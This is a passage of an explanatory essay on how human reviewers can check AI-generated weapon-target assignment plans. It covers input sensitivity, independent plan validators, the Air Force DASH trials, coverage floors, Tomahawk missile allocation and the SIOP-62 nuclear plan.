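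Pace still matters because it determines how many old errors lead to strikes before anyone notices them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and confirm that targets are legitimate. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, said this harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI could speed up this kind of error if it simply copied existing tasks.

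The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target data with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. At Minab, there would have been plenty of mismatches to find. The comparison would also raise false alarms, and an enemy could label a bunker as a school, so a mismatch should prompt a closer look rather than remove the target automatically.

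### What the target is worth

Target values are judgments, so no test or photograph can confirm that T1 is worth 10. A reviewer can check the values with the commander, or with the staff officer who turned the commander's priorities into numbers, and compare them with the order for the operation. This takes a few minutes for three targets. If there are several hundred, the reviewer could check the highest-valued targets and a sample of the rest.

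Only the ratios between the three target values affect which plan is best, since doubling all three would double every plan's surviving value. In Plan 2, B leaves a fifth of T1's value and A leaves a fifth of T2's. D is equally effective against both targets, so it is best assigned to the more valuable one. If only T1's value is uncertain, Plan 2 stays best as long as that value is between 8 and 32. A commander who is confident that T1 is more valuable than T2, but not several times more, therefore doesn't need to establish that T1's value is exactly 10.

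The formula adds up the targets' values separately, so no choice of numbers can fully account for targets whose values depend on each other. For example, a missile launcher may be worth very little once the radar that guides it is gone. A reviewer who knows about such a link should ask whether the planners allowed for it.

### How likely each drone is to succeed

The probabilities should come from test firings and earlier strikes, and weapons testers and analysts can check them. Reading an existing record takes minutes, but producing a new one could take weeks of firings. The reviewer can do neither in combat, but can ask how many firings a figure comes from and whether the conditions were similar to the current ones.

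The number of tests matters more than people tend to expect. Suppose B's 0.8 comes from eight successes in ten tests. A drone that really succeeds only 54 percent of the time would do at least that well in about 9 percent of such trials, so ten tests leave considerable doubt. With sixteen successes in twenty tests, the figure falls to about 1.5 percent. More tests on a range without jamming won't help much if the enemy is jamming, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the drone performs without it.

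### Which inputs decide the plan

The 54 percent in that example is the point at which Plan 2 stops being the best plan. Let $b$ be B's true probability of destroying T1, and keep every other input as recorded. Plan 2 then leaves

$$10(1-b)(0.6) + 1.6 + 2.0 = 9.6 - 6b$$

At the recorded $b = 0.8$, Plan 2 leaves $9.6 - 6b = 4.8$. The plan from the warhead example, which sends A to T1, B and D to T2, and C to T3, leaves 6.36 whatever $b$ is, because it doesn't use B against T1. The two plans tie at $b = 0.54$. If B's true probability is 0.5, Plan 2 leaves 6.6 and the other plan is better.

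The best assignment also changes if B's probability of success against T1 is above 0.84, because D then adds less at T1 and would do more good at T2.

A solver can find such tipping points for every input. When only one input varies, each plan's surviving value follows a straight line, and a tipping point is where another plan's line drops below the recommended plan's. In the example, a program can compare all 54 lines directly. For larger problems, it can change one input, solve again and check whether the recommended plan changes. With 20 drones and 10 targets, there are 200 probabilities and 10 values, so trying one high and one low figure for each takes 420 runs. At one second per run, they take seven minutes on one computer and less on several. Finding the exact tipping points takes more runs.

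The example has eleven probabilities, one for each drone and target within its reach. Only four of them can change the best plan through an error of 0.3 or less:

| Probability | Recorded | Plan 2 stays best | Example of an error | Points lost by keeping Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against T2 | 0.8 | from 0.75 up | true figure 0.5 | 0.84 |
| D against T1 | 0.4 | from 0.32 to 0.94 | true figure 0.1 | 0.44 |
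| D against T2 | 0.4 | up to 0.5 | true figure 0.7 | 0.32 |
| B against T1 | 0.8 | from 0.54 to 0.84 | true figure 0.5 | 0.24 |

A reviewer with time to question one probability should therefore probably start with A against T2. Changing A's 0.9 against T1, the highest figure in the original table, cannot alter the best plan, because even if A never missed T1, the best plan that sent it there would still leave more than 4.8.

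The last column matters because a nearby tipping point may lead to a plan that is barely better. If A's true probability against T2 were 0.74, D should move to T2, but keeping Plan 2 would lose less than 0.05 points. A display that listed only the nearest tipping points would have reviewers spend time on errors that small. It would be more useful to rank inputs by the points lost if they were wrong by a plausible amount, which requires someone to estimate how wrong each figure might be. If the solver is a heuristic, a change of plan may also reflect chance in the search rather than a real tipping point.

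Testing inputs one at a time misses errors that change the best plan only in combination. If B's true probability against T1 were 0.55 and A's against T2 were 0.76, neither error alone would change the best plan. Together they would raise Plan 2's surviving value to 6.62, while the plan that sends A to T1 would still leave only 6.36.

An error can leave the ranking of plans unchanged but make the whole strike less attractive. Suppose a jammer beside T1 halves every drone's chance of success there. Plan 2 is still the best of the 54 plans, so a list of tipping points could look reassuring, but the plan now leaves 8.4 instead of 4.8, and the commander might prefer to wait. Operators also can't use this method to check what T1 is. If T1 is a school, no value for it is correct, and it has to be removed from the target list.

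### What the solver is trying to achieve

The objective is an input too. Suppose the commander expects another fight in the afternoon and would accept one more point of surviving target value to keep one drone in reserve. In Plan 2, D removes only 0.8 points, so it should stay behind, but a solver that only minimizes surviving value will send it. The commander could spot the mismatch in under a minute if the display stated the objective in plain words instead of just calling the plan "optimal".

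One possible remedy is to let operators change the objective. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 30 people, only one of whom had military experience. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles, one of them armed, that searched for ten hidden targets. An automated planner assigned the tasks, while the participant identified targets and approved every weapon launch.

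Ten participants had a planner with a fixed objective. Another ten could choose one of five priorities at a time: covering area, carrying out search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The last ten could select any combination of the five. A selected priority got a weight of 1 and the others 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets got 0 when unselected, so that the planner would not propose strikes the operator hadn't asked for. Everyone flew two 20-minute missions, one with constant rules of engagement and one with new rules every five minutes. In the mission with changing rules, the rules forbade destroying any hostile target for the first ten minutes.

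The three groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance. At the start of the changing mission, when finding targets came first, members of the single-priority group found an average of 7.0 of the ten targets in five minutes, compared with 5.8 for the fixed group and 5.9 for the combination group, according to Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, the thesis behind the paper. But three of the single-priority group's ten members destroyed a hostile target while the rules forbade it, and nobody in the other two groups did.

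The planner assigned strikes in this group only when the operator had made destruction the priority. The three operators therefore presumably chose the wrong objective and then approved the resulting launch without catching their mistake. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was inexperience, poor training or the design. They suspect that changing the objective so often made errors more likely, since this group averaged 28.3 changes per mission, compared with 12.4 for the combination group. But three people are not much evidence. If three breaches fell at random among the 30 participants, all three would be in the same group about 9 percent of the time.

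The fixed group had the opposite problem. Its planner always gave weight to destroying hostile targets, so it kept proposing forbidden strikes. Clare reports that all ten operators cancelled at least one, nine cancelled two or more, and none let a forbidden strike through. That is a good record, although the rule was very simple. But the cancel button also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown, and many operators never changed it back, so the next plan had a wrong input even though they had been right to refuse the strike.

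Operators who could combine priorities rated their performance and confidence highest. They also answered questions about the mission more accurately, but one still wrote, "I feel like a lot is hidden from me". Mission results were much the same, so their confidence is weak evidence that the plans were better.

Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues that asked a similar question but had only six participants. The best plans, as measured by mission time and target value, came from an interface that did not let people change the objective. Participants said afterwards that they had also considered other factors, including how much risk they would accept. Their changes made the plans score worse, but the score did not include risk, so a commander who cared about risk might have preferred their plans.

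## Checking that the plan can be carried out and breaks no rule

Once the inputs look sound, the reviewer needs to check that the force can carry out the plan without breaking a rule. Software is far better than a person at most of this work. Suppose a fault in the solver produced a plan that sends drone D to T3. A checking program would look up the pairing, find that T3 is out of D's reach, and reject the plan. A person would probably catch the error in a list of four pairings, but less reliably in a list of 100.

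The check is a long series of small comparisons. For a plan with 20 drones, they are:

| Check | What the program compares | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Each weapon used once | The plan with the list of available drones | 20 |
| Range | The distance to the target with the drone's reach | 20 |
| Fuel | The fuel needed for the whole route, including any waiting, with the fuel on board | 20 |
| Timing | The arrival time with the start and end of the attack window | 20 |
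| Munition fit | The warhead with the type of target | 20 |
| No-strike areas | The route and aim point with each protected area | 20 per area |
| Conflicts between vehicles | Each drone's route and timing with every other drone's | 190 |

In every row except the last, doubling the number of drones doubles the number of comparisons. The no-strike row can still require many comparisons, since checking 20 drones against 500 protected areas takes 10,000.

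The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of drones. Each of $n$ drones could conflict with $n-1$ others, and counting each pair once gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to check. That makes 6 pairs for the four drones in the example, 190 for 20 drones and 4,950 for 100. At ten seconds a pair, a person would need about half an hour for 20 drones and almost 14 hours for 100. A program that compared the positions of all 4,950 pairs at every second of a 20-minute flight would make about six million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in roughly a second.

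Plan 2 could contain such a conflict. B and D both attack T1, and if D arrives a few seconds after B, smoke from B's warhead may hide the target from D's camera. Each pairing is fine on its own. But if D always misses in the smoke, T1 keeps 2.0 points instead of 1.2, and the plan leaves 5.6 instead of 4.8. Someone who noticed the conflict could send D to T2 instead, which would leave 4.96, only 0.16 more than 4.8. Holding D back until the smoke clears might keep the total at 4.8.

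Some conflicts appear only among three or more vehicles. If three drones each need their own radio channel and only two channels are free, every pair of drones passes the check but the plan fails, so the program also has to count the users of each shared resource. Vehicles can also depend on each other. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Captain Steven Mohan, an air battle manager, describes a complicated request as a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support, and a data link. The two weapons and the intelligence aircraft may be useless without the data link.

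### How common conflicts can be

In *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Shin, Lee and Choi (2019) simulated two launchers defending against six incoming missiles. They marked 30 possible interception points on each missile's path, 180 in all. They then compared every interceptor flight from one launcher with every flight from the other, counting a collision risk whenever two interceptors came within 50 metres of each other. They also looked for cases where an interceptor's seeker, the sensor that guides it at the end of its flight, might lock on to a friendly interceptor instead of the target.

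About 1 percent of the 32,400 combinations risked a collision, but 50 percent risked seeker interference. The collisions fell into recognizable groups, such as crossing paths, but Shin and colleagues found the interference cases hard to categorize, which suggests that a reviewer couldn't learn to spot them by eye.

The conflicts also made the problem much harder to solve. Without them, the solver took 0.1 seconds and used ten interceptors. With them, it took three hours and used eight. It found its final plan in under 100 seconds and spent the rest of the time proving that no better plan existed. The plan that ignored interference had the better score, although some of its interceptors might have chased each other. A developer under time pressure therefore has reason to leave such constraints out, because the solver then runs faster and its results look better.

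Checking a finished plan takes much less time than finding the best one. Ten interceptors form only 45 pairs, and once a program has the table of conflicts, it can look up every pair almost instantly. A force that cannot wait three hours for the best plan can still check whether the plan it has contains a conflict.

### A checker written apart from the solver

A solver normally applies its constraints while it searches, but its plan still needs a separate check because the programmers may have misunderstood those constraints. If their code reads D's reach of 40 kilometres as 40 miles, the solver may treat T3 as reachable, and any test that uses the same code will repeat the error. A different team should therefore write the checker, working from the written orders and the weapons' documentation. The checker should also recalculate the surviving value, which takes almost no time and would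 expose a wrong total.

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI in which programs work out sequences of actions, have used such checkers, which they call plan validators, for over twenty years. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe a validator they built for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. It reads problems in PDDL, a standard language for describing what each action requires and changes.

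VAL checks a plan by simulating it, without having to look for an alternative. It starts with a list of facts about the situation and moves to the first moment when something happens. It checks that the facts meet the requirements of every action due at that moment, updates the facts with those actions' effects, and moves to the next moment. At the end, it compares the final facts with the goal. Fox and Long explain in *PDDL2.1* (2011) that simulation is enough for the basic versions of the language because a plan is finite.

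*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) precisely states an extra rule for actions that happen at the same moment. Neither action may change a fact that the other requires, and neither may make true a fact that the other makes false. Suppose B and D share a runway that must be clear for take-off. Either could take off alone, but B's take-off makes "the runway is clear" false, so D cannot take off at the same moment. The validator applies the rule to every pair of simultaneous actions.

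Some requirements must hold throughout an action. Howey and colleagues give an example from their work on operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander. Its battery charged from sunlight while its equipment drew power, so the charge could be adequate at the start and end of a period but fall too low in between. VAL calculates the charge over the whole period and reports when it is too low. An electric drone that has to wait near its target presents the same problem.

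When a plan fails, VAL can also list what would have to be true for it to work, for example that a machine must be on before a process starts. With a message such as "T3 is out of D's reach", a reviewer knows what to fix and doesn't have to search for the fault, as they would after reading only "plan invalid". According to *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025), PDDL's rules are so complex that doing the whole check by eye is hard even with complete information.

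Checkers can also be faulty. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports that the plan checker VAL accepted some wrong plans. It could confuse a fact about objects called "OA" and "OB" with one about "O" and "AOB", presumably because the names look the same when run together. The competition problems had never exposed this bug, although VAL had checked thousands of plans. A similar bug in a drone checker could confuse drone 1 on target 12 with drone 11 on target 2.

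Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a new validator and a computer-checked proof that it accepts a plan only if the plan meets their definition of validity. That definition is about 50 lines long, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL, so a person can realistically read it. The validator checked most competition plans in a fraction of a second and the slowest in about five seconds. The proof does not cover the code that reads the input file, and it can't establish that the definition is right.

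The reviewer relies on the checker because it is simpler than the solver. Abdulaziz and Koller warn that a complicated planning language makes the validator complicated as well, which defeats its purpose. This is less of a problem for assignment plans, because most of the comparisons in the table above need little code. The checks for route conflicts and fuel consumption need more code and deserve more testing.

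### Constraints nobody wrote down

A checker can test a plan only against the rules someone has given it. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team behind the Air Force's DASH trials, described a typical gap in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software might match a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without accounting for cloudy weather. Cloud can block infrared light, so the weapon might never find its target.

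Plan 2 sends drone A to T2. Suppose A has an infrared sensor and there is low cloud over T2. A has the range, fuel and right warhead, and it arrives on time, so the plan is feasible and an independent checker will pass it. But if A cannot see T2 at all, Plan 2 leaves 1.2 + 8.0 + 2.0 = 11.2 points instead of 4.8, which is worse than Plan 1.

Once someone notices the cloud, the staff can easily correct the plan by forbidding the pairing or setting its probability to zero. The solver will then return the plan from the warhead example, which sends A to T1 and leaves 6.36. Noticing the cloud is harder, because the reviewer has to know which sensor A carries, know the weather over T2, and connect the two, while the screen shows only "A to T2" and perhaps a probability of 0.8.

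Claude described the errors in the second DASH trial as subtle ones of this kind. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) adds that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. A plan with an obvious error, such as sending tanks on an air mission, would be easier to reject.

Operators may lack the expertise to check a plan. The second trial included Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, but the operators came from the Air Force. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He also saw a benefit in the software suggesting options he wouldn't have thought of. However, a reviewer is least likely to notice a missing constraint in those suggestions. An ordinary servicemember using the Autonomous Vehicle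 Orchestrator to direct a mixed fleet would face the same problem.

Some constraints cannot go into the model. Howey and colleagues note that human planners may have political, ambiguous, secretive or changeable goals that no planning language can express. A reviewer might know that a friendly reconnaissance team is hiding near T3, but security rules keep its position out of the shared database. The software cannot account for the team, so the reviewer has to stop any plan that would endanger it, possibly without being able to tell the staff why.

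An interface could help reviewers find missing constraints by listing the factors the model includes, since nobody can list everything it omits. Reviewers can compare this short list with what they know about the day. If it shows range, fuel and timing but not weather, they know to consider the weather.

### The DASH experiments

The best public evidence on how often computed plans fail comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. In each two-week round in Las Vegas, software teams build planning tools and military operators try them in simulated combat.

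In the first round, in April 2025, American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the tools sped up decisions sevenfold and led to three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then headed the programme, said machine errors were "on par with human error".

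The second round, in July 2025, was closest to the assignment problem. Its task, "match effectors", was to find the best available weapon for a given target. Six companies and one military team built tools for it. Claude told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense calculated that this was 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure, saying that recommendations came 16 times faster. The exact speed-up is therefore uncertain, but no published figure suggests that people could keep up with the software.

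Some of the plans would not have worked in practice. One omission probably caused most of the bad recommendations from the tool that scored only 70 percent, since Ohlund estimated that correcting a single algorithm would have raised its score above 90. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in "checks and balances".

The third round, in September 2025, required full courses of action, which combine the main weapon with the aircraft, sensors and other support it needs. American, Canadian and British operators took part. In this round, the best tool's plans were 97 percent viable, against 48 percent for the human plans. The Air Force Test Center reports that the software accounted for risk, fuel, time constraints, routing and the make-up of the force.

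In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund explained why the human score was so low. The organizers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems that spanned several services, put them under stress, and allowed them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Real performance data is classified, so everyone worked with unclassified substitutes. Before the trial, people and software received about 20 pages of documents, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Many of the humans forgot or misremembered the details, while the software, according to Ohlund, retained them.

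The winning company had also standardized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, which a headquarters at war might not have time to do. The 97 percent figure is the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind either percentage. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute.

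Weather was only partly included. Because of limits in the simulation, staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The third round is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described after the second round. A viability score covers only the faults the graders looked for. If they had also forgotten about the cloud over T2, they would have counted Plan 2 as viable.

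The Air Force has held at least two more rounds in 2026. In May, a larger trial called MASH linked tools from different companies in sequence. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the weapons for it, and the third added the supporting forces. Operators served as expert evaluators and looked for weaknesses in the software's decisions, according to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and could complete five or six with the tool. Analysts were still working on the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared.

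Constraints can also be lost when one tool passes its output to another. If the first tool has data showing that a target is under cloud but passes on only the location, the second may assign an infrared weapon to it. Each tool could be correct by its own rules, so testers need to check the final plan as well as each step.

The latest round took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). In the same article, Henley says the scenarios included real-time changes to the rules of engagement and problems without a perfect answer. When the rules change, the checker needs the new version immediately and must recheck plans that a reviewer has already approved. The Air Force has published no viability percentages for either 2026 round, so the 97 percent from 2025 is still the best public figure.

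### When the reviewer is the weaker planner

In the third round, people produced viable plans only 48 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the best tool. It is therefore not obvious why people should check the tool's plans for viability, though Claude argued after the second round that a human would have to do so for the foreseeable future.

Part of the answer is that the 48 percent measures how well people make plans under pressure, and they were not asked to judge finished plans. Someone who could not have designed a route for D may still know that a bridge on it has collapsed. But a reviewer can also reject good plans, and the effect of rejecting one depends on what replaces it.

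Suppose a reviewer catches two-thirds of bad plans and wrongly rejects 5 percent of good ones. Both rates are hypothetical because no published DASH results show how often operators caught a bad recommendation. The table shows how many of 100 plans would be viable if the reviewer replaced every rejected plan either with their own, which would be viable 48 percent of the time, or with a new plan from the same tool.

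| Viable plans from the tool | After replacement with the reviewer's own plans | After replacement with new plans from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
| 97 | 95.4 | 98.8 |

With the weaker tool, the reviewer helps in both cases. With the stronger tool, the same reviewer does harm by writing the replacements. They catch two of the three bad plans but also reject about five good ones, and roughly half of their replacements fail. To avoid doing harm, they would have to wrongly reject no more than about 2 percent of the good plans.

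The last column is somewhat optimistic, because a solver that did not account for the cloud will make the same mistake again unless the staff add a constraint before the next run. To write that constraint, they need the reviewer's reason for rejecting the plan. If the reviewer can only press "reject", the next plan may be different but contain the same mistake.

The human score in the third round also reflects people forgetting figures from the briefing documents, which matters less in review because a checking program can look those figures up. A reviewer would gain little by spending ten seconds comparing D's fuel with its route after a program has already done so. That time would be better spent asking what has changed since the staff built the model, and whether the reviewer knows anything about the targets or weapons that the model leaves out.

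Reviewers may also want to correct a plan instead of rejecting it. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third round, called some of the tools' outputs "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. But a correction can introduce a new fault. If a reviewer moves one drone in a plan for 20, its new route could conflict with any of the other 19, so the corrected plan should go back through the checker before anyone approves it.

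## Checking that the important targets are covered

A plan can rest on sound inputs and break no rule, and still leave an important target almost untouched. This is hard to see in a list of pairings, which has one line per weapon, because one target's weapons may be scattered through it. It is easier to see in a coverage table, which has one row per target and gives the target's value, the weapons the plan sends, and their combined chance of success. For the two plans in the running example, the table looks like this:

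| Target | Value | Plan 1 sends | Chance of success | Plan 2 sends | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 10 | A | 0.90 | B, D | 0.88 |
| T2 | 8 | C, D | 0.70 | A | 0.80 |
| T3 | 5 | B | 0.20 | C | 0.60 |

The chance of success is 1 minus the chance that every weapon misses. For B and D at T1, that is 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. The display should calculate this, because a reviewer in a hurry might add the two drones' chances, which gives an impossible 1.2, or average them, which gives 0.6 and makes the pair look worse than B alone.

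The table has one row per target. With 20 drones and 10 targets, there are 10^20 possible plans, but the table has ten rows, which a person can read in a minute or so.

Plan 1's weak spot is fairly clearly T3, which has only a 0.20 chance of being destroyed. Although T3 is the least valuable target, it accounts for more than half of the plan's surviving value. That is a good reason to ask for another plan, but a better one may not exist, because most of the force might have been unable to reach T3.

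### The best weapon on the top target

A reviewer with little time will probably look at the top row first and check whether the most valuable target has the best weapon for it. This check is misleading here, because the reviewer would approve Plan 1, which sends A to T1, and flag Plan 2, which doesn't.

Of the 54 possible plans, 18 send A to T1 and so pass. The best of them leaves 6.36 of the 23 points of target value, so all 18 are worse than Plan 2. One of the 18 sends all four drones to T1 and none to T2 or T3, which leaves 13.06 points.

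The rule is based on how effective A is against T1, but the assignment should depend on how much better A is than its replacement at each target. Using B instead of A lowers the score by 1 point at T1 (10 × 0.1) but by 4 points at T2 (8 × 0.5), so A has a comparative advantage at T2. A reviewer would do better to ask how much the plan would lose if the next-best weapon took over the job.

The rule works in some cases. If T1 were worth more than 32, the best plan would send both A and B there. If all the drones were identical, no plan could put the best one on the wrong target. But a reviewer can't tell from the top row alone whether they are looking at one of these cases.

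Reading every row helps more. Plan 2 is 0.02 worse than Plan 1 at T1, but 0.10 better at T2 and 0.40 better at T3. Someone who sees both columns side by side could probably pick the better plan without calculating the surviving value.

### Adding a coverage floor

Sometimes a good total isn't enough. If T1 is a launcher that can hit the commander's own ships, the commander may want a minimum probability of destroying it, whatever happens elsewhere. This is a coverage floor. For a floor $f_j$ on target $j$, the plan must satisfy

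$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{M}(1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \ \ge\ f_j$$

Suppose the commander sets a minimum of 0.9 for T1. Plan 2 reaches only 0.88, so it fails. A reviewer can see this by comparing two numbers, and a program can do the same for a thousand targets.

The reviewer can't see how much fixing the breach would worsen the result. The best plan that meets the floor is the one from the warhead example, which leaves 6.36, or 1.56 points more than without the floor. T1's chance rises by 0.02, while T2's falls from 0.80 to 0.58 because B and D replace A on T2.

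With a solver, finding the price takes one more run. A few more runs give the price of other floors on T1:

| Floor on T1 | Weapons on T1 in the best plan | Surviving value | Price of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | B, D | 4.80 | none |
| 0.90 | A | 6.36 | 1.56 |
| 0.95 | A, B | 7.00 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | A, B, C | 9.90 | 5.10 |

The target value lost by raising the floor increases in steps because drones can't be divided. A commander who chose 0.9 because it is a round number might accept 0.88 after seeing this table, while one whose ships are in range of T1 might give up more target value to reach 0.95. Either choice could be reasonable, but a reviewer who rejects Plan 2 just because it falls below the floor unknowingly gives up 1.56 points of the commander's target value.

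Sometimes no plan can meet every floor. With these four drones, no plan gives both T1 and T2 at least a 0.9 chance. Sending B and C to T1 and A and D to T2 gives 0.90 and 0.88, and swapping C and D gives 0.88 and 0.90. The solver can report that no feasible plan exists, but someone then has to decide which floor to relax, and the reviewer may not have the authority to do that.

The reviewer should also check what each plan's figure depends on. The 0.90 against T1 comes from drone A alone, while the 0.88 for B and D assumes that their misses are independent. If everything that stops B also stops D, the true figure is only 0.80, so the reviewer can reasonably treat the two plans as further apart at T1 than the table suggests.

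### What the force can still do afterwards

A coverage table describes one strike and leaves out what the force could do next. A commander who wants one drone in reserve would probably keep D, because holding it back loses only 0.8 points, compared with 3.0 for B or C. But D can't reach T3, so it couldn't help if a new target appeared there.

The US Navy has had this problem with the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that ships and submarines fire at land targets. An officer called the Tomahawk strike coordinator divides a strike's tasks among the available ships, and the fleet command approves the result. *Optimizing Assignment of Tomahawk Cruise Missile Missions to Firing Units* (Newman, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2009) describes software for dividing the tasks and shows with a small example why this is difficult.

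A destroyer and a cruiser each carry four missiles of three variants. Each ship keeps its missiles in a single block of launch cells, and only one missile in a block can be powered up at a time. The strike has two tasks with the same launch time, so each ship has to take one. Task 1 needs a T1 or a T2 missile, preferably the less capable T2, and task 2 needs a T1. (These are Newman and colleagues' names for missile variants and have nothing to do with the targets T1 to T3.)

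| | Destroyer | Cruiser |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles before the strike | T1, T1, T2, T3 | T1, T2, T2, T3 |
| Left if the destroyer takes task 1 | T1, T1, T3 | T2, T2, T3 |
| Left if the cruiser takes task 1 | T1, T2, T3 | T1, T2, T3 |

Both allocations carry out both tasks with the same variants, and both leave two missiles of each variant in the force. A coverage table and a count of the remaining missiles would therefore be identical for the two allocations.

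But if the destroyer takes task 1, the fleet can no longer launch two T1s at the same moment, because both are on the same ship, and it can't launch two T2s together either. If the cruiser takes task 1, the fleet can do both. The second allocation is clearly better, and a careful person could work that out by hand. Newman and colleagues grant that inspection might be enough here, but say it is too complex with several ships and several tasks whose times conflict.

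The software has eight goals. The first is to leave as few requirements as possible without a missile, which is a coverage check. Others include avoiding busy ships, evening out the number of missiles left on each ship, and using the least capable missile that will do the job. The last is to keep the follow-on salvo as valuable as possible.

The published version of that last goal is simplified and scores each block of launch cells only by the most valuable missile left in it. If T3 is the most valuable variant, the two allocations in the table get the same score, because each ship still has its T3. Newman and colleagues note that the goal can be extended to count every variant. A reviewer who sees "follow-on capability: best possible" would need to know which version produced it.

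The software can either give each goal a weight and add them up, or take the goals in order of priority and never sacrifice a higher one for a lower one. Newman and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can't reach every efficient plan, meaning every plan that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. The plan that meets the 0.9 floor on target T1 is one it can't reach. No values for the three targets would make a solver pick that plan, because either Plan 2 or a plan with A and B on T1 always scores better. A commander who wants it has to set a floor, since raising T1's value won't produce it.

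The team also compared its software with human coordinators, using inputs and allocations that one of its students recorded for 13 strikes or salvos at two exercises of the Navy's Third Fleet. In ten of the 13, the coordinator left some requirements without a missile, up to 11 in one case. The exact version of the software met every requirement in all 13 and usually took less than a minute. The coordinators' plans also scored worse on the other goals, and their follow-on salvos were worth 29 percent less on average, so they had not given up coverage to gain something else.

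These were trained officers, and a coverage table would show an unfilled requirement. They may have known about the gaps and lacked the time to close them. Newman and colleagues describe a job with many conflicting demands and great time pressure, often done on top of other duties.

Even the best possible plan can leave gaps in coverage. When the researchers merged the salvos from each of three large strikes into a single problem, their best plans left 4, 3 and 21 requirements unmet, and the solver proved that no plan could do better. A reviewer couldn't tell that from looking at 21 empty rows. One of the team's students wrote a module that suggests why a task has no missile and what might free one up. Shifting the launch window usually helped most.

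The Tomahawk strike coordinator (TSC) can overrule the software by tying a task to a particular ship or ruling a ship out. In the paper's appendix, the heading for the constraints includes the phrase "whim of TSC". Newman and colleagues consider this control essential because, in their experience, planners find ways to avoid "black box" tools they can't influence. A reviewer who doubts that A should go to T2 can also use it to force A onto T1, run the solver again and compare the scores, which differ by 1.56 points.

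### The first nuclear war plan

Reviewers of American nuclear war plans had far more time than a drone operator would. In 1960 a joint staff drew up the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62), which assigned the nuclear weapons of all the services to targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. The National Security Archive, a research institute, puts the full strike at over 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets, or about three per target.

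Much of that number comes from coverage floors, the minimum probability of destruction that planners set for each target. Weapons were inaccurate and some were duds, so planners could not count on even an 80 percent chance of destroying a target with a single weapon fired from another continent, as the journalist Fred Kaplan explains in Asterisk's *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation*. If one weapon has a 75 percent chance, two have a 94 percent chance and three have a 98 percent chance. A floor of 80 or 90 percent therefore requires two weapons, and a floor of 95 percent requires three.

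The sources all agree that the floors were high, but they disagree on the exact figures. Energy Skeptic's *The Nuclear Bomb is Back!*, a blogger's notes on Kaplan's book *The Bomb*, lists 7 targets at 97 percent, 213 at 95, 592 at 90 and 715 at 80. But Admiral Arleigh Burke, then head of the Navy, complained in a cable of 22 November 1960 about a 97 percent floor for 202 aim points. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites similar evidence from the historian David Rosenberg. Kaplan's figures are for the final draft, so the planners may have changed the floors after Burke's cable, or the two sets of figures may measure different things.

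Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, explained the price to the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, in February 1961. Lowering a 90 percent floor to 70 percent would halve the force required, and raising it to 99 percent would double it. The assignment formula gives the same answer. If every weapon has the same chance $p$ of success and misses are independent, the number needed to reach a floor $f$ is

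$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1-f)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Going from 90 to 99 percent exactly doubles the top of the fraction, and going from 90 to 70 percent multiplies it by 0.52. Apart from rounding up to whole weapons, these ratios don't depend on how good the weapons are. An official with no access to the target list could therefore have checked York's claim on paper.

### Kistiakowsky's three days in Omaha

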